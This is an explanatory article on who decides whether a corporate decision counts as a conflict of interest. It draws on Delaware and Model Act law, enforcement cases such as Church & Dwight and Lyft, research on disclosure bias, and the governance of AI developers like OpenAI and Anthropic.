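# Who Decides Whether a Decision Counts as a Conflict of Interest: Corporate Evidence and AI Developers' Boards

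## How recusal rules work and the step they depend on

A recusal rule keeps people out of company decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. In April 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI developer OpenAI, had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had personally invested $375 million. The House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated the report in a letter asking OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies. OpenAI refused to invest, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026).

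Most people would see the possible conflict in that proposal, but it is harder to see one in a contract with a supplier that employs a director's sister, or in a product launch that would raise the value of shares the whole board owns. A recusal rule has no effect until a person or group decides whether the matter counts as a conflict of interest, and for whom. That decision is the conflict determination, and whoever makes it is the determining body.

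### Loyalty, disinterest and the courts

Much of the vocabulary comes from Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Directors there owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of loyalty, which means they must act in good faith for the company and may not use their position for themselves. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide, gives examples of breaches, such as causing the company to enter an unfair transaction in which the director has an interest, or profiting from its confidential information. Related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its directors, officers, large shareholders, their families or firms they have an interest in, are still legal. They are sometimes sensible, as when a founder owns the one building that suits the company and offers it at a low rent.

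Recusal means staying out of both the discussion of a matter and the vote on it, but people also use the word for less than that. GeekWire reported that Altman, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said his recusal from dealings with Helion covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Such a recusal would not necessarily cover the earlier conversations, in which a deal usually takes shape.

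Independent directors are easy to confuse with disinterested ones. An independent director has no disqualifying ties to the company under stock exchange rules, a general status that carries over from one meeting to the next. A director is disinterested in a particular transaction if he or she has no material interest in it and no material relationship with someone who does. A retired banker with no other ties to a software company is independent of it. If the company proposes to buy his daughter's start-up, he is not disinterested in that purchase, although he may be disinterested in everything else on the agenda. Lawyers also use "independent" for a director who is not beholden to an interested person, as Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* does. Courts used to decide case by case whether a director was disinterested, according to Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026), but Delaware's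 amended Section 144 now presumes that directors of listed companies are disinterested if they meet the exchange's independence criteria and are not parties to the deal.

When a conflict involves several directors, or an investor who chose some of them, one director's recusal may not be enough. The board can then form a special committee, a temporary committee of disinterested directors that negotiates, approves or rejects the transaction. The Delaware Court of Chancery reviewed claims against members of such a committee in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, decided in July 2026. A private company needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on its board. A special committee negotiated the financing, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*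 (2026). The investors received debt that, if converted, would raise their share of the stock from about 25% to nearly 85%, heavily diluting the other owners. Current and former stockholders sued the committee's members for breach of duty, and the court dismissed the claims.

When stockholders sue over a decision, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies. The default is the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the plaintiff rebuts it, the court asks only whether the decision was rational, so a decision that turned out badly can pass. Entire fairness, a far stricter test, traditionally applies when conflicts leave the board without a disinterested majority, and it requires the defendants to show that both the process and the price were fair. *In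 re Trados*, a 2013 Chancery ruling reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, adds that an honest belief in the deal's fairness is not enough. Enhanced scrutiny falls between the two, and judges use it in recurring situations such as a board resisting a takeover. Delaware also has safe harbors, procedures that protect a conflicted transaction from damages and court orders if the company follows them.

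The same contract at the same price can therefore pass one test and fail another, and the outcome depends largely on who had a conflict.

### From disclosure to review

When everything works, a conflicted matter passes through five stages:

1. Disclosure. The person with the interest tells the board about it. The law firm Skadden (2020) advises directors to report promptly any facts that could raise a question about their disinterestedness. That is a lower bar than reporting only what the director personally thinks disqualifying.
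2. Conflict determination. The determining body applies a definition of conflict to those facts and decides who, if anyone, it covers.
3. Recusal or a special committee. The company separates the conflicted people from the matter, ideally with an information wall: measures that keep them from receiving information about it or influencing it.
4. Decision. The remaining directors, or the committee, approve the proposal, change it or turn it down.
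5. Later review. A court, or sometimes a regulator, examines what happened.

A failed conflict determination is the failure that outsiders are least likely to notice. If a board forms a committee that does careless work, the committee will still have a mandate, minutes and probably an adviser's report, all of which a plaintiff can challenge. In *Drakes Landing*, Simmerman and colleagues report, stockholders complained that the committee had not run a proper market check, a test of whether anyone else would offer better terms. They lost, but the judge had a process to assess.

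If the determining body instead classifies the matter as ordinary business, nobody leaves the room, no committee meets, and the minutes show a routine vote. A stockholder who later has doubts starts with little evidence and has to overcome the business judgment rule. Courts can correct a wrong classification, and the *Trados* opinion describes how to analyze, director by director, who was disinterested, but somebody has to know enough to bring the case. An insider who conceals an interest also leaves little record, but has broken a rule and may answer for it. After a misclassification, the insider can truthfully reply that the board knew the facts and saw no conflict.

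### An invented illustration

The figures below are invented. They show how losses at successive stages combine and do not estimate how any real company behaves.

Suppose 100 decisions truly involve a conflict, and insiders disclose 80 of them. The determining body classifies 60% of those 80 as conflicts, which leaves 48. The company handles 90% of the 48 with real separation, so about 43 of the original 100 decisions are protected.

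| Invented scenario | Disclosed | Classified as conflicts, of those disclosed | Real separation, of those classified | Protected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 60% | 90% | 43 |
| Perfect separation | 80% | 60% | 100% | 48 |
| Perfect disclosure | 100% | 60% | 90% | 54 |
| Better classification | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65 |

At the starting point, 20 decisions never came to light, about 5 failed at separation, and 32 reached the determining body and went ahead as ordinary business. Perfect information walls would save only about five more decisions, because they apply only to matters that someone has already classified as conflicts. Raising correct classification to 90% would save about 22.

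The ranking depends on the starting figures. If disclosure were at 40% and classification at 95%, disclosure would be the stage to repair. Real rates would be hard to establish because misclassified decisions leave so little evidence. Changing one rate may also change the others, since an insider who expects to be excluded from the discussion after disclosing has a reason to disclose less. Some of the 57 unprotected decisions would have been fair deals anyway.

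### Capture, narrow definition and the opposite error

A conflict determination can wrongly come out as "no conflict" in two ways. In capture, the body making the determination favours the insider and finds reasons why the rule does not apply. Its members may owe him their seats or expect to need his goodwill. In narrow definition, an honest body applies the rule correctly, but the rule does not cover the matter. One way to tell which has happened is to imagine strangers with no stake in the company applying the same text to the same facts. If they would reach a different answer, the problem is capture. Otherwise the problem is the definition, and fixing it requires rewriting the rule, since new members would reach the same answer. The two can occur together, for instance where an insider helped to draft the definition.

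Capture is hard to prove. In *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 Delaware Supreme Court case also in Open Casebook, a parking company's board gave Leo Fink, who was 75 and owned 47% of the stock, an employment agreement worth $150,000 a year plus a share of profits, followed by consulting pay for life. A stockholder alleged that the directors had agreed only because Fink had personally selected every one of them. The court held that the complaint's facts were not specific enough, but allowed the stockholder to amend it. Plaintiffs sometimes succeed at this stage. In an opinion from the Delaware Courts, a judge found that a plaintiff had adequately pleaded, a much lower standard than proof, that a special committee and management had put an investor's goals ahead of stockholder value in bad faith. Both disputes concerned people approving a deal rather than a separate body deciding whether a conflict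 existed. But the same loyalties would affect such a body, which usually leaves less evidence for a plaintiff to cite in a complaint.

Boards should not call every decision a conflict. Suppose the company in the invented example also takes 900 decisions that involve no conflict. A broader rule that catches 90% of the disclosed conflicts, but also flags one in ten of these ordinary decisions, would produce 72 justified recusals and 90 needless ones. Each needless recusal removes someone who may understand the matter best, and each special committee takes time and money.

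Altman's testimony gives an example of this trade-off. He had a significant personal stake in Reddit when OpenAI negotiated a $200 million data deal with it. According to GeekWire, he said the board asked him to take part because he had the most context. That can be a good reason, but a captured board would give the same one, so it settles little unless someone records who weighed it and what alternatives they had. Delaware has had a similar argument about its courts. Decisions such as *In re Match Group* extended entire fairness review of transactions with controlling stockholders (shareholders with enough votes or power to direct the company). Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) explains that the resulting concern about predictability led the legislature to amend Section 144.

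### Two kinds of conflict at an AI developer

At an ordinary company, the body that decides whether a conflict exists mostly looks for private financial interests, such as a director's shares in a supplier, an officer's loan, or a relative's firm. These interests also exist at AI developers, and they can be large, because the people who run these companies often invest in related energy, chip and software businesses.

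Some AI developers have a further kind of conflict because of their legal form. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. OpenAI's for-profit arm has been a PBC since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A mission conflict is a decision on which investors' financial interests and the stated public purpose may favor different choices, such as whether to delay a profitable model for more safety testing. One decision can involve both kinds of conflict. For example, a director who owns shares in a chip supplier might vote on whether to buy its chips for a model that the safety staff want to postpone.

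Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that this tension is very rare. They know of only three firms that took investors' money and then let self-appointed guardians override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, under Unilever's ownership. Bosch and Patagonia have mission-minded owners but no outside investors, and at Hershey and Novo Nordisk the controlling entity's mission largely matches what investors want. Three firms are too few to support much prediction, but the comparison helps explain why ordinary conflict rules, written for companies without this tension, may have no category for it.

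Under Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director's ownership of the company's stock does not alone create a conflict of interest when the director balances profit against public benefit, unless it would at an ordinary company. A body that applied this definition honestly could let a director with a fortune in company stock vote on whether safety should delay revenue. Such a provision is practical because shares in the company may be spread across most of the board, and recusing every holder could leave nobody to decide, whereas a private stake in a supplier usually affects only one or two people. Mission conflicts are also harder to recognise, because public benefit is harder to measure than profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's governance arrangements give it wide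 leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

Both developers have tried to give people without a financial stake a larger say. OpenAI (2019) announced that only directors without such a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Someone must identify those decisions for the rule to work. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that public benefit corporation status permits directors to balance public interests against profit but does not align their incentives with the public's. It therefore created the Trust, whose trustees are meant to be financially disinterested and generally elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The board still manages the company, so it is initially up to the directors to recognise a mission conflict in a particular launch or contract.

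## Disclosure: what the determining body is told

A determining body can assess only the interests it knows about, and it usually learns of them from the people who hold them. American public companies collect most of this information through a directors' and officers' (D&O) questionnaire, which directors and senior executives fill in once a year. Some organisations also keep a running register of each person's shareholdings and outside positions, which staff can check against a proposed contract. Directors still have to disclose when a particular deal involves one of their interests, even if that interest is already on file.

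The questionnaire exists largely because companies have to report to investors. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024) explains that stock exchange rules generally require a board to determine whether each director is independent, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the company to identify the independent directors in its proxy statement, the document stockholders receive before they vote. A listed company must also report any transaction above $120,000 in which it takes part and a director or other related person has a direct or indirect material interest.

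Each channel has gaps, and all of them work better for financial interests than for friendships. If a director signs the form in January and buys shares in a supplier in March, the form was accurate when signed but is out of date by the time the supplier bids. A register will show the purchase if someone updates it, but it may name an investment fund without listing what the fund owns. Disclosure at the time of a deal depends on the director noticing the connection.

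### The friendship at Church & Dwight

James Craigie was chief executive of Church & Dwight, a listed maker of consumer goods, until 2015, and stayed on its board. From 2019 the board classified him as independent, based partly on his answers to questionnaires. The SEC alleged that he was a close friend of one of the company's senior executives. According to the SEC's *James R. Craigie* (2024), the two couples took six trips together across eight countries, and Craigie spent more than $100,000 on travel for the executive and the executive's spouse.

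The company's questionnaire listed commercial, industrial, banking, consulting, charitable and family ties as examples of relationships that might matter. The list was explicitly incomplete and did not include friendship. In 2021, 2022 and 2023, Craigie answered "no" to a separate question about "any other relationship" with the company or its management, according to the securities law blog Cooley PubCo (2024).

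The board and the stockholders who elected Craigie as an independent director relied on those answers. The omission mattered most in 2022, when the chief executive was thinking of retiring and Craigie's friend was a possible successor. Craigie told the friend about the confidential search. He also proposed an outside candidate without mentioning that the candidate was a friend and former supervisor of his friend, and he and the friend discussed how the friend might later succeed that candidate. When the company learned of the friendship in 2023, it halted the search and the chief executive postponed his retirement. Craigie settled without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to a $175,000 penalty and a five-year bar from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

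Foley & Lardner's *SEC Enforcement Action Against Church & Dwight Director* (2024) calls the facts fairly extreme and says they give little guidance on when an ordinary friendship compromises a director. Craigie had told the executive to keep the trips quiet, and during the SEC's investigation he sent the executive a letter with instructions to destroy it after reading. A better disclosure form would probably not have stopped him from hiding the friendship.

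It might help a more candid director with a milder friendship, who could read the same list of examples and honestly leave the friendship out. Foley & Lardner and Skadden both advise directors to err on the side of disclosure. A director who omits a tie because he thinks it immaterial has decided for himself that it isn't a conflict, without anyone else knowing.

### When the board knows of the interest but not its size

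In early 2019 a large shareholder of the ride-hailing company Lyft wanted to sell about 7.7 million shares before the company went public. Fortune (2023), citing people familiar with the deal, identified the shareholder as Carl Icahn. The sale needed the board's approval, so Lyft formed a special committee. A director whom the shareholder had placed on the board proposed that he or an affiliate buy the stake, and the committee agreed on conditions that included a minimum price. The director's employer, an investment firm, then set up a vehicle to buy the shares for about $424 million, with money from an outside investor.

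Lyft therefore knew that the director had a connection to the buyer, and the sale contract mentioned a relationship with a sitting board member. But according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Lyft, Inc* (2023), he did not tell the company about his pay. He was to receive half of the management fees from the deal and 85% of the performance fees, which depended partly on the gap between the purchase price and the price at which Lyft went public. His share came to $9.8 million, though he and the firm later negotiated it down to a lower seven-figure sum. He stood to earn more if the seller got less, even though the seller had put him on the board to represent its interests.

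It is unclear whether the committee would have acted differently had it known about the fee. The SEC's order was against Lyft, which had left the sale out of the related-party transactions in its 2019 annual report. Investors therefore could not learn of the director's interest from the report either. Lyft paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The central dispute in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in June 2020, was how much detail a director must give the board. John Haley was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a professional services company. He was its chief negotiator in a merger with Willis, a larger insurance broker, and was going to run the combined company. After Towers investors criticised the terms, the two sides prepared to renegotiate. Before they did, a major Willis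 stockholder showed Haley a proposal under which his long-term equity pay could rise fivefold. According to the complaint, he did not tell his board. He then negotiated an increase in the special dividend for Towers stockholders from $4.87 to $10 a share, which Reynolds (2020), a legal journalist, describes as just enough to win their approval.

Potter Anderson's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* sets out what the stockholders had to allege to overcome the business judgment rule:

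- Haley had a material self-interest in the transaction.
- He failed to disclose it to the board.
- A reasonable board member would have regarded it as significant when evaluating the deal.

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case because the directors already knew that Haley would get the top job and probably a large raise. Justice James Vaughn, the lone dissenter on the Supreme Court, agreed that the formal proposal would not have changed their votes. The majority held that general updates to the board could fall short of the duty to disclose. It gave weight to a disinterested director's testimony that he would have wanted to know about the pay discussions before Haley went back to negotiate.

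The majority's view fits how boards use such information. Directors who know only that their negotiator expects a raise may reasonably leave him in charge. If they learn that someone on the other side has shown him a figure five times as high, they might send somebody else. The court ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient, and no trial tested them. The parties settled for $75 million in a federal case and $15 million in Delaware, according to a notice from the plaintiffs' law firm BLB&G. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that directors should ask their negotiators about conflicts rather than wait to be told.

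### Why honest people under-report

According to the SEC, Craigie deliberately concealed his friendship. Psychologists have found that people who don't mean to deceive also misjudge how their own interests affect them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and the others that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but nobody's real pay or client depended on the answer, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put the participants on their guard.

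A second experiment, with 112 members of the public, tested whether people could set such a role aside. Some acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictitious company. After advising their side, they gave the experimenters a private valuation and could earn a cash bonus if it came close to an expert panel's estimate of $14 million. Sellers' agents still gave an average valuation of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents gave an average of $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

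Agents paid a flat fee were also biased, and the form of payment made no significant difference. In a third experiment, spending a few minutes getting acquainted with the client made no significant difference either, although that is a poor test of what years of friendship might do. *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?* reports that expertise reduced unconscious bias in a laboratory experiment with European auditors.

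None of these participants filled in a conflict form, but a director who must report "material" interests makes a similar private judgement about herself. She may sincerely but wrongly conclude that her stake in a supplier is too small to sway her. Asking her which companies she owns shares in makes that error less likely, because someone else then judges whether the stake is material.

### Whether disclosure can make advice worse

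Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that even full disclosure of a conflict can lead advisers to exaggerate, because they feel free to do so once they have warned their audience, or because they want to offset the scepticism they expect. Cain's doctoral thesis, which has the same title, describes their experiment in detail. The researchers had 147 students play either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar from a distance for about ten seconds, read the advice and guessed the value, earning more the closer they came. The jars held $18.16 on average.

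| | Adviser earns more if the guess is accurate | Adviser earns more if the guess is high, not disclosed | Adviser earns more if the guess is high, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made estimators discount the advice somewhat more, but the advisers had raised their figures by more than that. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right only because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed the average towards the truth. Individual guesses were further off. The fall in estimators' earnings between the last two columns was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

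A second study, with 261 participants, used four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested $236,137 when the conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. A later replication also found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. On its own, the replication found little or no effect on estimators' accuracy, but across the two sets of results estimators were financially worse off with disclosure.

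Other experiments have found that disclosure can reduce bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it did so where advisers thought clients were supposed to come first, but increased bias where self-interest was the norm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

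Unlike the estimators in all of these experiments, a board can send the adviser away. If disclosure leads to recusal, the insider gives no further advice that he could exaggerate. The danger is greatest when an insider discloses an interest, the determining body finds no conflict, and he stays to argue for the deal. His position is then close to that of the advisers in the last column, and his colleagues may feel that they have already dealt with the problem.

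### Judges who disclose and decide

Federal judges in the United States disclose their own financial interests and also decide, in the first instance, whether those interests require them to step aside. The law bars them from hearing a case if they know that they, their spouse or a minor child living at home owns even one share in a party. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* compared judges' annual disclosure reports with court records and counted 131 judges who had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families held stock. Some blamed their staff, or misspelled company names that had kept the courts' conflict-checking software from flagging the cases.

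The rule on shares is about as clear as such a rule can be, so a narrow definition cannot explain most of these cases. The judges had disclosed their holdings in their filings, where the reporters found them, but no one independent of the judges routinely compared the filings with the cases. Carelessness may account for many of the failures, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish it from bias.

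Congress responded in 2022 with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act, which requires judges to report most securities trades within 45 days and the courts to publish the reports in a searchable online database. Litigants can now check the reports themselves, and purchases no longer go unreported for months until the annual form is filed. The judge still usually makes the first decision on recusal.

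A company could copy much of this by requiring prompt updates, asking for facts instead of opinions about materiality, and having someone other than the director compare the answers with each proposed deal. That would probably catch a forgotten shareholding, and it would make a false answer easier to prove. It would help much less with a mission conflict, where the directors' shares in their own company may all be on file already and the open question is whether owning them counts as a conflict.

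## How the definition of a conflict includes or excludes a decision

Once an interest is known, the determining body has to compare it with a definition of conflict. The definition may be a closed list, which covers only the facts it names, or an open standard, which describes the danger, such as impaired judgement, so that someone must then decide whether the facts fit. Dooley (2011), in *Rules, Standards, and the Model Business Corporation Act*, gives the example of driving laws, where a limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

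Delaware relies mainly on an open standard. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that an American Bar Association committee maintains for state legislatures, has a closed list for directors' conflicts, so the same friendship can be a conflict under one and not the other.

### Delaware's open standard

A director who is a party to a transaction is not disinterested in it, and it is usually easy to tell who is a party. It is harder to judge whether a director has a material interest or a material relationship, terms that Section 144(e) of the Delaware Code defines separately.

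A director's material interest is a benefit with several qualifications attached:

| Words in the definition | Effect |
|---|---|
| "actual or potential benefit" | A payment that may never arrive can count, such as a bonus due only if a merger closes. |
| "including the avoidance of a detriment" | Escaping a loss can count too, such as a deal that would end a lawsuit against the director. |
| "other than 1 which would devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally" | A gain that all stockholders share does not count, such as a rise in the share price. |
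| "reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment" | The benefit has to be big enough to sway this director, and her own assurance that it would not is not decisive. |

The definition contains no dollar figure. A $50,000 consulting fee might sway a retired academic but not a billionaire, so the body deciding whether a conflict exists may need to know something about the director's finances as well as the deal.

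A material relationship can be "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other". Because the list includes "other", a friendship as close as James Craigie's at Church & Dwight could qualify, even though the company's questionnaire had not mentioned friends. The relationship must again be one that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

The friend or relative must also have a material interest, which for anyone who is not a director means a benefit that would be material to them. Suppose a company is considering a contract with a supplier that employs a director's sister. If she would keep the same job and pay whether or not the company signs, she probably has no material interest in the contract, so the director remains disinterested however close the two are. If half her salary is commission on the contract, the determining body must then consider their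 relationship.

A definition that counts a benefit as a conflict only if it is material to the person who receives it can miss a distorted incentive. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of an institutional investor that owns 1% of a company and 5% of another company that wants to buy it. If the price is $10 a share too low, the investor loses $100,000 as a seller but gains $500,000 as a part-owner of the buyer, so it has a financial incentive to vote for the low price. Under a narrow definition of "interested" that covers only the buyer and its affiliates, its vote counts as disinterested. Under Delaware's statute, the answer would depend on whether the benefit is material to that investor, and a net gain of $400,000 might not be material to a large fund.

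Boards have few rulings so far to guide them on such questions. The law firm Haynes Boone says it is still unclear how courts will interpret the two "material" standards that Delaware added to Section 144 in 2025.

### The Model Act's closed list

Under Subchapter F of the *Model Business Corporation Act* (2016), a director has a conflict in a transaction if he is a party to it, knows that he has a material financial interest in it, or knows that a "related person" is a party or has such an interest. Related persons include a spouse, anyone living in the same home, and relatives from grandparents to nieces and nephews, along with those relatives' spouses. The term also covers the director's employer and any other company or nonprofit on whose board he sits. The Act's official comment calls these categories "specific, exclusive and preemptive".

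If a transaction falls outside the definition, a court may not block it or award damages on the ground that the director had an interest in it. Some facts therefore come out differently in the two systems:

| Situation | Delaware's standard | Model Act's list |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a director's close friend | Possibly a conflict | No conflict, unless they live together |
| Contract with a favourite cousin | Possibly a conflict | No conflict |
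| Small contract with a stepbrother the director hardly knows | Probably no conflict | Conflict |
| Contract with a firm on whose board the director also sits | Depends on the strength of the tie | Conflict |
| New divisional headquarters in the director's small home town | Possibly a conflict, if she gains from it | Not covered, because it is not a transaction |

The list therefore counts some decisions as conflicts that it shouldn't, and misses others. It also excludes every non-financial interest, so a director's devotion to her old university does not make a deal with the university a conflict. A deal with a supplier is not a conflict either if her money manager has bought a large stake in the supplier without telling her, because an investment she does not know about cannot sway her.

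The drafters accepted these results for the sake of certainty. In their comment, they concede that some transactions just outside the line will closely resemble others just inside it, but argue that companies need to plan and that the gains from certainty exceed any "potential and uncertain" losses. Dooley, the Act's reporter, describes the confusion before Subchapter F. Older statutes provided that a properly approved deal would not be void "solely" because of a director's conflict, and courts disagreed about what that left open. At least one court made the director prove that the deal was fair even though disinterested directors had approved it.

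Critics of closed lists object that they encourage people to work around them. An insider who wants to steer a contract towards his family can choose a cousin instead of a brother. Dooley concedes the general problem in discussing a different rule, which determines when stockholders must vote on a sale of assets. A law that required a vote only if a company sold *all* its assets would "invite game playing", since the company could hold back a trivial amount. His solution is to set a better threshold. Under the Model Act, a company can skip the vote if the business it keeps accounts for at least 25% of its assets and 25% of either its revenue or its pre-tax income. A percentage works for assets because accountants can measure them, but there is no comparable way to measure a friendship.

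The cousin's contract could still be challenged. Dooley explains that, under another section of the Act, a director may be liable for a decision improperly motivated by outside influences. The official comment also suggests that a director with an unlisted interest consider recusal to avoid any appearance of impropriety. But this leaves the director to judge first whether to step aside, and an insider who chose the cousin because cousins are not on the list is unlikely to volunteer.

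Judges can fill gaps more easily in an open system. UCLA law professor Stephen Bainbridge points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Lost Opportunities of Delaware's Proposal* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that Section 144 had never dealt directly with contracts between a company and a director's relatives. He cites *Bayer v. Beran*, a 1944 New York case in which the court used judge-made principles to resolve a dispute about a corporation that had hired its president's wife. Under Subchapter F, a court could not add a missing relative to the list.

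State legislatures can adopt only part of the Model Act. By 2020, 33 jurisdictions had adopted all or substantially all of it, according to the American Bar Association's *Model Business Corporation Act Annotated* (2020). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8.31* nevertheless uses an open definition, which covers any transaction with the corporation in which a director has a "material direct or indirect interest".

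### Dollar lines and ordinary business

Some definitions include a numerical threshold, which makes part of the determination almost mechanical. The eCFR's *(Item 404) Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* sets the SEC's threshold for related-party transactions at $120,000. Disclosure also requires a material interest, so a $5 million contract may not need to be disclosed while a $130,000 contract does.

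The $120,000 threshold applies to the whole transaction, so an insider's share can be smaller. PwC's *Item 404 — Transactions with Related Persons, Promoters and Certain Control Persons* reproduces the SEC staff's example of a company that leases property from an unconnected landlord for far more than $120,000. A related person negotiates the lease and receives a commission below $120,000 from the landlord. Because the commission depends on the lease's value, the company should still report the lease if the related person's interest is material. The company, usually through its managers and lawyers, judges whether the interest is material when it prepares its filings, and the SEC may challenge that judgement later, as it did at Lyft.

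Stock exchanges use numerical limits to decide who can be an independent director. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director fails the test if she has received more than $120,000 in direct compensation from the company, excluding directors' fees, in any 12-month period during the past three years. She also fails if she works for another firm whose payments to or from the company exceeded $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the past three years. An employee of a supplier with $400 million in revenue could therefore pass this second test even if the supplier sold the company $8 million of goods a year. The board must also decide that she has no other material relationship with the company, so directors apply both the numerical limits and this open-ended standard to their own colleagues.

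American regulators are reconsidering some of these rules. In early 2026 SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested raising Item 404's thresholds or replacing them with a "more principles-based approach to materiality", according to Haynes Boone (2026). A separate SEC proposal would end the lower threshold for smaller companies, Faegre Drinker (2026) reports. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November, would also amend Item 404. Morrison Foerster writes in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) that the existing requirements remain in force. A higher threshold would let companies withhold more deals from investors, and a broader materiality test would give companies more discretion over what to report.

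Many company policies also exempt dealings in the "ordinary course" of business, which sensibly lets a director buy the company's products at the usual price without a board meeting. The *Model Business Corporation Act* has no such exemption by name, but its comment reaches much the same result. Junior managers usually handle routine purchases at a large company, and a director who doesn't know about a purchase has no conflict. If she does know, the normal market price usually makes it easy to show that the deal was fair.

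If a definition exempts "ordinary" transactions, a manager who classifies a contract as routine may keep it from the people who would check it for conflicts. A software company's standard licence is easy to classify, but an AI developer's tenth contract for computing power might be routine in form and still commit billions of dollars to a supplier in which an executive owns shares. An exemption based on published prices is harder to apply too broadly than one based on how often the company signs similar contracts.

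### Social ties that independence tests miss

Conventional tests of independence, which cover financial and family ties, can pass directors who have strong reasons to favour the chief executive. In *It pays to have friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) studied boards at Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2005 and also counted social ties, such as a shared university, military service or home region. By the conventional test 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were still independent when social ties counted too, so the extra test reclassified more than a quarter of the boards that had passed the conventional one.

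Companies whose boards passed both tests paid their chief executives significantly less. Chief executives' pay and their likelihood of leaving were also more closely linked to performance at those companies. Hwang and Kim conclude that a considerable share of conventionally independent boards are not independent in substance.

The study compares companies that may differ in other ways, so it cannot establish that social ties caused the higher pay. A shared university is also a rough sign of friendship, since two directors from the same university may never have met and close friends may have nothing in their biographies to connect them. The results are better evidence that the conventional test misses something than that any particular director is compromised. A company that recused every director who shared a background with the chief executive would exclude many who had no loyalty to him.

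Charitable gifts are another kind of tie. *Affiliated Corporate Donations and Director Independence* (Cai, Xu and Yang, 2016) found that chief executives were paid more at companies that donated to charities connected with their independent directors. Another version of the paper links the excess pay to charities connected with the compensation committee, the directors who set the chief executive's salary. The 2016 version also found that companies with weaker governance tended to make these donations, so poor oversight might explain both the gifts and the pay. Even so, a director who raises money for a hospital has a reason to please its corporate donor, although she receives nothing herself.

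### When a founder counts as a controlling stockholder

The definition of control affects every deal between a company and its dominant owner, because controlling stockholders face additional rules. According to Faegre Drinker, Delaware's courts traditionally found control if a stockholder owned more than 50% of the voting power or actually exercised control over the company's business. The second test required no minimum shareholding.

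Elon Musk owned about 22% of Tesla when it bought SolarCity, a solar energy company in which he was the largest stockholder. In 2018 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the purchase, holding that it was reasonably conceivable that he controlled Tesla. In 2024, after a trial about his Tesla pay package, the court found that he had controlled that transaction with a similar stake. It based this on his ties to the directors and his influence as chief executive as well as his votes. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

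The 2025 amendments to the Delaware Code set a minimum for this kind of finding. A stockholder now qualifies in one of three ways:

- owning or controlling a majority of the voting power
- having a right, for example by contract, to choose nominees who make up a majority of the board and to have them elected
- having power functionally equivalent to a majority owner's, through at least one-third of the votes together with power to exercise managerial authority over the company

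Suppose two founders are each chief executive of their company, and neither has a contractual right to choose the board. The first, with 22% of the votes, no longer counts as a controlling stockholder, even if she is irreplaceable and has friends in most of the board seats, as the court thought of Musk. The second, with 32%, doesn't count as one either, although he needs far fewer allies to win a stockholder vote.

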